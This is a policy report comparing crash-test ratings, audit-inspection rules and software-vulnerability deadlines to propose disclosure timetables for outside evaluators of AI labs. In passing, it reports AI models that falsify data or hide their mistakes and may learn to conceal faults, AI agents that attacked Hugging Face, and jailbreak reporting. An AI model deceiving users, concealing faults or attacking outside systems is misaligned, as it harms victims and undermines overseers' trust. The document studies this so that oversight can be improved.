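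A survey of American dealers gives a rough idea of how much a good score helps sales. On August 14, 2012, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded research body, published the first results of a new frontal test. The Volvo S60 was one of two cars out of 11 to earn the top rating. *Survey of Volvo Dealers about Effects of Small Overlap Frontal Crash Test* (Cicchino, 2012) reports that dealers sold 41% more S60s in the week after the announcement than in the week before.

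That figure overstates the test's effect, because sales were slow the week before. Compared with the week before that, S60 sales rose only 16%, and sales of all Volvos fell. The S60's share of Volvo sales is more informative, and it suggests that the rating increased S60 sales, at least for two weeks. Among dealers with figures for all four weeks, the share was 30% and 33% in the two weeks before the week of the announcement, then 40% and 39% in the next two.

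Like crash-test programs, Stanford's Transparency Index grades companies without their permission, but AI companies have not come to support it as carmakers came to support crash tests. A public grade may have little effect on a company unless its customers act on it.

### Evidence on designs and injuries

Car designs changed in ways that match the tests. *The European New Car Assessment Programme* (Van Ratingen, Williams and colleagues, 2016) describes stronger passenger compartments, more side airbags and safer dashboards. Several of these researchers worked for Euro NCAP or its members, but accident records support their view that higher-rated cars are safer. *How Do Euro NCAP Results Correlate with Real-Life Injury Risks?* (Lie and Tingvall, 2002) found that in collisions between two cars, those with three or four stars were about 30% safer than those with two stars or no rating. The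 difference applied to severe and fatal injuries but not minor ones, and did not necessarily hold for every model. *Comparison of Euro NCAP test results with Folksam car model safety ratings* (Lie, Kullgren and Tingvall, 2005) estimated that each extra star was associated with a 12% lower risk of severe or fatal injury.

These studies show that the stars reflected real differences in safety, but not how much of the improvement the ratings caused. New European crash-test laws took effect in October 1998, so manufacturers would have had to strengthen their cars anyway. Because no law required four stars, the rush to exceed the legal minimum is better evidence of the ratings' influence.

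Ratings did much less for pedestrians. Euro NCAP has published scores for pedestrian protection since 1997, but the European Commission called the industry's response "very poor" at a time when only one car had earned four stars and fewer than 7% had earned three. Scores improved markedly after 2009, when Euro NCAP combined its separate ratings into one, so that a car could no longer earn five stars while neglecting pedestrians. The EU also adopted a new regulation on pedestrian safety that year.

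The most likely reason for the delay is that car buyers are not the people their cars hit. The same problem could arise with AI. Customers may switch to a competitor if a model falsifies their data, because that harms them directly. They have less reason to switch if a model could help a stranger make a biological weapon. If so, a lab would lose fewer sales from publicity about that danger, and would also face less commercial pressure to fix the fault.

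### Designing to the test

Critics of ratings object that manufacturers learn to pass the test without making cars safer in general. Euro NCAP saw early signs of this. The seating rules meant that the dummies' knees always hit the same small areas of the dashboard, and manufacturers generally kept those areas free of hazards. Real people's knees can hit almost any part within reach. Euro NCAP found hard structures elsewhere on the dashboard, and it inspected the whole dashboard and took points off for hazards.

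The new American test of 2012 was a stronger check. Since 1995 IIHS had crashed cars with 40% of their front hitting a barrier, and by 2012 almost every model earned its top rating. In the new small-overlap test, only 25% of the front hit the barrier, as when a car clips a tree. Such crashes largely bypass the structures that absorb the force in a wider collision. Among cars with the top rating on the old test, they accounted for nearly a quarter of the frontal crashes that killed or seriously injured people in the front seats.

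Insurance Journal's *Luxury Cars Lag in Frontal Crash Safety* (2012) lists the ratings of the 11 luxury and near-luxury cars: two good, one acceptable, four marginal and four poor, including the Mercedes C-Class and Audi A4. Automotive Fleet's *Acura TL, Volvo S60 Draw Top Ratings in New IIHS Frontal Crash* quotes Adrian Lund of IIHS as saying that most carmakers designed their vehicles "to ace" the existing frontal tests.

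Manufacturers soon designed for the new test too. By 2016, 13 of them had changed the structure of 97 vehicles, and nearly three-quarters of these earned the top rating afterwards. IIHS had tested only the driver's side, so it then tested the passenger's side of seven small SUVs with top ratings. Only one did as well on that side, according to IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016). Three were rated acceptable, two marginal, and the Toyota RAV4 poor. The barrier pushed up to 13 inches further into the RAV4 on the passenger's side than on the driver's.

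IIHS was partly responsible for this, since it had encouraged manufacturers to fix the driver's side first if that was quicker. The RAV4 did well on its passenger's side in the older, wider test, which other organisations also ran in countries where the driver sits on the right. No other organisation ran the small-overlap test, so manufacturers had less reason to protect both sides. AI evaluators could likewise make it harder for labs to design to the test by using different methods and keeping some of them secret, as the British institute does. This reason for keeping tests confidential does not apply to their results.

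Designing cars to the test still saved lives. IIHS's *Small overlap front crash rating program delivers real-world benefits* (2023) found that drivers of top-rated cars were 12% less likely to die in a frontal crash than drivers of poor-rated ones. About 10% of cars earned the top rating when the test began, but by 2023 nearly all did, on both the driver and passenger sides. The benefit is probably larger in the small overlap crashes that the test imitates, but the study covered every kind of frontal crash because crash databases don't identify small overlaps.

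### Testing AI models without permission

Evaluators can test some AI models without the maker's help. They can use a released model through its public interface or study a downloadable one on their own computers, as American government testers did with Chinese models. But paying for an interface gives an evaluator less independence than buying a car, because a lab can close the evaluator's account, whereas a carmaker cannot take back a car to prevent a crash test.

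If evaluators can test a model after its release, a lab's reasons for refusing an earlier test change. In the hypothetical example at the start of this report, the net value of granting access was −$3 million after subtracting a $9 million expected loss from publicity, so a lab refused if it could do so without the public knowing.

Suppose the evaluator will test the model after release anyway and is just as likely to publish what it finds. If the later test would catch every fault, refusing early access costs the lab the same $9 million, so it does better to agree. If the public interface would reveal only half of the faults, refusing costs $4.5 million, and the lab still agrees. It refuses only if the later test would catch fewer than a third. Early access also gives the lab more time to repair faults found before launch, which makes it more attractive.

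This pressure is weakest where outsiders depend most on the lab. Outsiders can use a public interface to find out that a model cheats on tasks, but not whether staff ignored a warning or switched off a monitoring system. They also can't buy access to a model that a lab uses only internally, like the one behind most of the Hugging Face attack. The prospect of later tests may persuade a lab to share a model before launch, but it gives the lab little reason to admit embedded evaluators.

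Euro NCAP's *Vehicle Selection, Specification, Testing and Retesting Protocol* (2025) allows any car on sale to enter the programme. If a car is still unrated six months after the first registrations, one of Euro NCAP's member organisations can pay for the test. A manufacturer that then withholds required data gets no score for that part of the assessment, which gives it a reason to provide information that testers cannot buy. Euro NCAP keeps the data it receives strictly confidential but publishes the rating.

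AI evaluators could publish a similar scorecard for every major released model, with no credit for anything the lab declined to show. Customers could then see when a lab had refused. Six months would be too long to wait, because a lab may replace its flagship model before then. The scorecard would also have to identify the version tested, because AI evaluators sometimes test early versions of a model, whereas Euro NCAP rejects cars fitted with prototype parts.

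Such a scheme would need enough money and staff to make later tests likely. Euro NCAP's members can pay for a test that a manufacturer doesn't want. METR has not published tests of some major models, even after their release, so a lab that refuses early access today can reasonably hope that no thorough outside test will follow.

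## Publication deadlines in audit inspection and software security

Crash testers publish a bad score without waiting for the manufacturer to improve the car. The US audit regulator and most software security researchers wait, but only until a deadline. The regulator permanently withholds certain criticisms if the audit firm fixes the fault within twelve months, whereas security researchers usually publish even if the company has fixed the flaw.

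### The twelve-month rule for auditors

Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002, after the collapses of Enron and WorldCom. The board inspects firms with 100 or more public-company clients every year and the rest at least every three years. A firm that wants to audit public companies in the United States must register and accept inspection, so it can't refuse access the way an AI lab can.

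Each inspection report has two main parts. Part I describes individual audits that fell short, and is published when the PCAOB first releases the report. Part II criticises the firm's quality control, meaning the training, supervision and internal checks that should prevent bad audits. The PCAOB publishes those criticisms only if the firm fails to address them to the board's satisfaction within twelve months, according to PCAOB's *Remediation*.

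According to the PCAOB's *Additional Insights on the Remediation Process* (2023), its staff judge a repair by asking whether the firm changed anything and whether the change addresses the criticism, is well designed, was in operation by the deadline, and works. If a repair can't be finished in a year, the staff may accept a plan with milestones and evidence of serious progress. The board then decides on each criticism separately. A firm that loses has 30 days to ask the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to review the decision, and the PCAOB publishes the criticism unless the SEC overturns the decision.

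It makes sense to publish the failed audits at once but protect the criticism of management, because a firm cannot undo an audit it has already signed but can still fix a weak training programme. A threat to publish the criticism therefore has some chance of changing the firm's behaviour.

### Deloitte's criticisms become public

In October 2011 the PCAOB released criticisms from its 2007 inspection of Deloitte. Treasury & Risk (2011) called this the first public report of unresolved deficiencies at one of the "Big Four", the largest accounting firms. According to Accounting Today's *PCAOB Unseals Deloitte Criticisms*, inspectors found that the auditors' support for important parts of an audit too often "consisted of management's views". An auditor is supposed to check what managers say. Compliance Week reported that the inspectors also had concerns about supervision, training and how staff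 got advice on difficult questions.

When the criticisms were published, Deloitte had a new chief executive and the findings were about four years old. PCAOB's *Board Statement Regarding Publication of Inspection Report Quality Control Criticisms* cautioned that publication reflected only a firm's work in the twelve months after the report, not later repairs. Investors therefore learned that Deloitte had missed the twelve-month deadline, but not whether its audits were still weak.

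The embarrassment did not prevent a repeat. In 2013 the PCAOB published more criticisms that Deloitte had not addressed, although VCPost (2013) noted that it also credited the firm for more recent efforts. In February 2025 the PCAOB published unaddressed criticisms of Deloitte for the fourth year in a row, and Thomson Reuters reported the same of Grant Thornton, a smaller firm. These firms may have been able to tolerate the publicity because large companies have few auditors to choose from.

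### Whether firms repair faults and clients leave

In 2026, the PCAOB staff's *Analysis of Satisfactory and Unsatisfactory Remediation Determinations* compared successful and unsuccessful repairs at 34 audit firms. Firms were far more likely to satisfy the board on a first-time criticism than on a repeated one. The analysis gives no overall success rate, so it can't show how often the threat of publication works. In the unsuccessful cases, some firms repeated training that had already failed, and at one firm only two of the seven partners who review audits attended the course meant for them. Others only asserted that their staff took due care. The PCAOB could reject these repairs because it asked for evidence, and an outside evaluator would need the same right to check an AI lab's repair before agreeing to keep quiet about the failure.

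Evidence is mixed on whether audit firms lose clients after disclosure. *Disclosure effects of the PCAOB part II reports* examined 158 disclosures from 2004 to 2012 and found that most auditor dismissals and resignations came within a year of disclosure. But Buslepp, DeLisle and Victoravich (2018), in *Does Part II of the PCAOB inspection report provide new information*, found no reaction to the release once they allowed for earlier changes in market share. Firms criticised for how they were managed had already lost clients between the repair deadline and publication. Clients seem to have known before the public did, perhaps because audit firms may tell clients' audit committees about private criticisms.

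Buslepp and colleagues' test is better because a firm already losing clients would probably have kept losing them whatever the PCAOB published. Their result suggests that the public release led firms to lose few additional clients, which would also help explain why criticisms of Deloitte kept recurring.

Small firms have more to fear from Part I. Research described by Compliance Week found that those whose reports listed deficiencies were more likely to lose public-company clients, usually to other small firms without a published negative finding. A good report can win business. Audit Analytics' *The PCAOB’s Effect on Auditor Market Share* summarises a study by Daniel Aobdia and Nemit Shroff in which the average inspected auditor gained 0.4 to 0.9 percentage points of market share, while heavily criticised auditors gained nothing.

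Some small American firms deregistered from the PCAOB, which means they gave up public-company audits. The PCAOB's disclosures of deficiencies influenced these decisions, and the influence was stronger when it disclosed more of them. Deregistering is the closest equivalent in auditing to a lab refusing access. However, publicity may have worked only indirectly, because a firm that is losing clients also has less reason to stay registered.

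Keeping the criticisms private also withholds useful information. Aobdia's *The Economic Consequences of Audit Firm's Quality Control System Deficiencies* used confidential PCAOB data on the largest firms and found that those with more quality-control faults did worse audits and spent more hours on them. A company choosing an auditor would want to know about these faults before the year was up.

### The rule in 2026

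The twelve-month rule still applies. On September 1, 2026, the PCAOB published additional parts of two older reports because the problems they described had not been fixed (PCAOB, 2026). Staff proposals released in August would keep the twelve-month period, which is set by law (PCAOB, 2026). The SEC has also approved changes to the quality control standard for firms. *SEC Approval of QC 1000 Amendments a 'Significant Milestone for the PCAOB'* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that the amended standard takes effect on December 15.

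The bigger problem is how long the board takes to decide, since a deadline for the firm is of limited use to the public if the board has none. According to PCAOB staff proposals, decisions have come between four months and three years after the repair period ended. For a report dated March 31, 2026, the repair period ends in March 2027, so at that pace the board would decide between July 2027 and March 2030. The staff suggest a target of four to nine months.

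Doubts have also grown about the findings that the PCAOB publishes immediately. The share of inspected Big Four audits with serious deficiencies fell from 20% in the 2024 inspections to 8% in the 2025 inspections, and from 28% to 5% at Ernst & Young. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) estimates the probability of so large an overall fall happening by chance at 1 in 14,000. The firms may have improved, as they had in earlier years. But the SEC had also replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members and cut its budget, and firms can privately challenge draft findings before publication. The post suggests that the regulator has become more lenient, but acknowledges that this is speculation about a confidential process.

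Outsiders can't settle the question because the law keeps the drafts and the firms' objections secret. METR's report on the Hugging Face attack had a similar weakness, since OpenAI commented on drafts that readers never saw. A publication deadline guarantees that a report will appear on time, but it doesn't prevent changes to the inspector's first draft.

### From legal threats to deadlines in software

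Software companies once treated people who reported flaws as a nuisance or a threat. In 2005, after the researcher Michael Lynn gave a talk about a weakness in Cisco's routers, Cisco went to court to stop him from discussing it further. Some researchers published flaws without warning because companies ignored private reports. Publication forced companies to act, but it also gave attackers the details before users could protect themselves.

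Under the compromise, called coordinated disclosure, a researcher reports the flaw privately, the company gets time to repair it, and the details then become public. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), at Carnegie Mellon University, has handled such reports since 1988 and passes them to every company affected. It normally publishes after 45 days, whether or not a repair is ready. Many companies also began paying for reports through "bug bounty" programmes.

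Google's Project Zero, a team that hunts for flaws in widely used software, allows more time:

| Situation | When Project Zero publishes details |
|---|---|
| The company has not repaired the flaw | After 90 days, or up to 14 days later if a repair is about to appear |
| The company repairs the flaw within 90 days | 30 days after the repair, so that users can install it |
| Attackers are already using the flaw and the company has not repaired it | After 7 days |

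In July 2025 Project Zero began a trial in which it announces that a flaw exists about a week after reporting it. The announcement names the company and product and gives the deadline, but no technical details. Outsiders can see which companies have a deadline to meet, and companies that build on the product know that a fix is coming.

Disclosure seems to speed up repairs. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora et al., 2010) estimated that it made a company nearly two and a half times as likely to release a repair at any given moment. For example, if a company had a 2% chance of repairing a secret flaw on any day, it would take about 34 days to have an even chance of a repair. If disclosure raised the daily chance to 5%, it would take about 14 days.

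The study measured the effect of publishing a flaw, which differs slightly from the effect of threatening to publish it. It is still better evidence for deadlines than anything in the audit studies, because it measured repair speed directly.

AI has made the length of these periods harder to justify. They suit flaws that skilled people find one at a time. AI systems can find many at once, so maintainers need longer deadlines, but AI also speeds up attacks, which is a reason for shorter ones. By 2026 AI agents could carry out attacks themselves, as the break-in at Hugging Face had shown. Suppose volunteers who maintain a free program can repair ten flaws a month, and an AI system reports 200 to them at once. After 90 days, 170 remain. Publishing the details would help attackers, but waiting is also dangerous because someone else's AI system may find the same flaws.

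### Reporting faults in AI models

People who find a way past an AI model's safeguards often have no such deadline. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, found that among the leading labs, only OpenAI and Anthropic offered concrete ways to report these faults. For the most dangerous subjects, such as biological weapons, researchers had to be accepted into a bug bounty and sign a confidentiality agreement. Anthropic's terms required them to get its consent before discussing any fault, even one it had already repaired. This effectively gives the company a permanent veto over disclosure, which the need for time to make repairs can't justify.

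Other labs were harder to reach. Rich Barton-Cooper reported a serious fault to xAI, now SpaceXAI, in October 2025 and got only an automated reply. Adam Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests unreleased models for several labs. He and Barton-Cooper write that even when FAR.AI has contacts at a lab, the lab disputes how serious a fault is and sets its own timetable for repairs.

Anthropic has been more open about cyberattacks than about biology. The American government reportedly had access to Claude Fable 5 shut down within days of its launch because of an alleged way to bypass its safeguards. Anthropic then set up a programme in which anyone can report such faults without a confidentiality agreement, publish them once the timing is agreed, and warn other affected labs. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the contrast with its biology programme to outside pressure, since the risks in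 biology are no smaller. That explanation would also fit OpenAI's behaviour, since it opened up to METR after a very public incident.

One proposal is for an independent clearing house that would receive reports, grade them by a common standard, alert every affected lab and the relevant governments, and set a limited embargo. FLARE-AI, a tool that university researchers released in July 2026, already sends reports about AI models into CERT/CC's process. Neither the clearing house nor FLARE-AI could force a lab to respond, but a clearing house that published repair times would at least show which labs were slow to fix problems.

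The labs' own industry body has approached the problem by type of information. Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* sorts what evaluators learn about biological risks into three groups:

| Who should be told | Examples |
|---|---|
| The public | Which models were tested, the general method, the main findings and the study's limitations |
| Trusted experts, other labs and government agencies | Detailed methods, detailed results and full descriptions of how an attack might unfold |
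| Only those who need to act | Specific weaknesses in a model, training data and private test questions |

Details of a specific weakness can be shared more widely once the lab has fixed it or after a set time. The Forum gives twelve months as an example, which is also the audit regulator's period. Twelve months is too long for AI, because a finding could stay private until the lab had replaced the model.

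The Forum's guidance is also unclear about the hardest case, a public model with a weakness that could significantly increase biological risks. It recommends naming tested models that are already public, but withholding the names of models with such a weakness. The sensible way to reconcile the two is to publish that the model has a serious unrepaired fault and withhold anything that would help someone exploit it.

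### What each rule would do to a lab's decision

The rules for auditors and for software would have different effects on a lab's willingness to be tested. In the invented example from the start of this report, testing was worth $6 million to a lab before any loss from publicity. There was a 50% chance of a negative finding, and its publication would cost the lab $30 million. Suppose that publication would cost only $10 million if the lab had repaired the fault first, and that the lab has an 80% chance of doing so.

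Under the audit rule, the lab loses $30 million only if it misses the deadline, so the expected loss is 0.5 × 0.2 × $30 million = $3 million, and access is worth $3 million. Under the software rule, the lab also loses $10 million if it meets the deadline, so the expected loss is 0.5 × (0.8 × $10 million + 0.2 × $30 million) = $7 million, and access is worth −$1 million.

| | Chance of repair at which a lab agrees, if it can refuse unseen | Chance of repair at which a lab agrees, if refusing costs it $5 million |
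|---|---|---|
| Audit rule: repaired faults stay private | Above 60% | Above 27% |
| Software rule: all faults become public | Above 90% | Above 40% |

More labs grant access under the audit rule, but the public learns less about their faults. If evaluators find 100 faults and labs repair 80 in time, the public hears about only 20. Outsiders can't tell a lab that repaired ten serious faults from one that had none, so a clean record is less impressive. If this reduces the benefit of testing by more than $4 million, the audit rule loses its advantage in the example. Making refusals public does more to increase access than either rule, since a lab with an 80% chance of repair would then agree under both.

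### Which faults need time

An embargo is useful only if the lab can do something with the time, and that depends on the fault.

Labs can repair some safeguards quickly, as OpenAI did during SecureBio's 18-day evaluation of GPT-6.2 Astra. Publishing a fault before it is repaired could help people misuse the model. Once a lab updates a model on its own servers, every user has the repair, so Project Zero's extra 30 days are unnecessary. People can keep faulty copies of a downloadable model, so the lab has to repair the fault before releasing it.

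Other faults are in the model's behaviour and take more training to fix. If a model falsifies data or hides its mistakes, a lab may need months to correct it and can't be sure the correction has worked. METR has warned that a model with fewer visible faults may have learned to conceal them. But news that a model hides its mistakes is little help to an attacker, and it gives customers a good reason to check the model's work. The main argument for an embargo here is that labs will agree to more testing if they get a fair chance to fix the faults first.

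A lab can't simply fix the remaining findings. If a model can give substantial help with a biological weapon, the lab can add safeguards or decide not to release it, but governments still need to know about the ability promptly. If managers ignored a warning, the lab can't undo that. For these findings, it would be useful to follow the PCAOB's division by publishing the particular failure soon, as in Part I, and giving the lab longer to correct the weak procedures behind it.

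### Three timetables

The following dates are a proposal based on these precedents. As in the earlier comparison of contracts, the evaluator reports its finding on April 1 and the lab plans to release the model on June 1. Each period starts when the evaluator first tells the lab about the fault.

| Date | Weak safeguard | Model that hides its mistakes | Dangerous ability and an ignored warning |
|---|---|---|---|
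| April 1 | Evaluator tells the lab | Evaluator tells the lab | Evaluator tells the lab's leaders and government testers |
| April 15 | | | Evaluator publishes the general finding and the fact that managers ignored a warning |
| May 1 | Evaluator publishes the fault and whether the lab has repaired it | Lab gives the evaluator a repair plan | |
| May 15 | Latest date for publication, if a repair was nearly ready on May 1 | | |
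| June 1 | | Evaluator publishes if the lab releases the model | |
| June 30 | | Evaluator publishes if the lab has postponed the release | |
| August 14 | | Latest date, if the lab is keeping to its plan and nobody is using the model | |
| October 1 | | | Evaluator publishes its criticism of the lab's procedures and an account of any repairs |

For the weak safeguard, a 30-day deadline is generous by the standard of GPT-6.2 Astra, and the 14-day extension is the same as Project Zero's. The evaluator itself tests the repair before calling the fault fixed. Even after the deadline, it never publishes instructions that could help someone cause mass harm. Software users can often protect themselves once they know how an attack works, but only the lab can repair a model on its servers.

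The lab gets 90 days to fix the model that hides its mistakes because retraining takes longer. It must submit a repair plan by May 1 to get an extension. The plan serves the same purpose as the milestones the PCAOB accepts. The evaluator should check the retrained model with tests the lab hasn't seen. Even if the model passes, the evaluator should report only that it no longer observed the behaviour.

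Two weeks gives the lab time to correct factual errors about the dangerous ability and point out details that would help an attacker. The evaluator can share its methods with government testers and trusted experts, as the Frontier Model Forum suggests. The lab then has until October to improve how warnings reach its leaders. This is half the year that auditors get, and the evaluator publishes whether or not the lab improves, because the lab may release several more models under the same management within a year.

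Evaluators would need to adapt Project Zero's early announcements. Project Zero reports so many flaws that one more attracts little attention, whereas an announcement that METR had found an unrepaired fault at OpenAI would make headlines. Evaluators could instead announce every test when it begins, before anyone knows whether it will find a fault, and give the date by which they will publish. An announcement would then reveal nothing about the lab, much as winning a Federal Reserve auction revealed little about a bank, and readers would notice if a report never appeared.

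### Urgent danger and early release

None of these periods should apply while a fault is causing serious harm. If an evaluator inside OpenAI had been the first to discover that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a 90-day embargo would have required the evaluator to keep quiet while Hugging Face was still looking for the attacker.

In such a case the evaluator should be free to warn the victims and the authorities on the same day. It should also publish a general warning, without the method, within seven days, or sooner if people need it to protect themselves. A lab will sometimes dispute the urgency, so the contract should name someone outside both organisations to decide within a day. The warning to victims should not wait for that decision.

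Once the lab releases the model, the evaluator should be free to disclose that a fault exists, but not how to exploit it. If the lab brings its launch forward from June 1 to April 20, the evaluator publishes on April 20 that the model hides its mistakes. If the weak safeguard is still unrepaired that day, the evaluator publishes only that a serious fault remains. It discloses what the fault concerns once the lab has repaired it or on May 1, whichever comes first. This lets customers wait for the repair and gives the lab a reason to finish it before the launch.

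Labs could get around this rule by changing the model slightly and arguing that the finding concerned a different version. The embargo should therefore end when the lab releases any version descended from the one tested, and the evaluator should be able to test the new version and report whether the fault is still there. Internal use should also count as release, since a research model that OpenAI never meant to sell did most of the damage at Hugging Face. If the lab abandons the model, the original deadline should still apply, because the methods that produced the fault may also have shaped the lab's next model.
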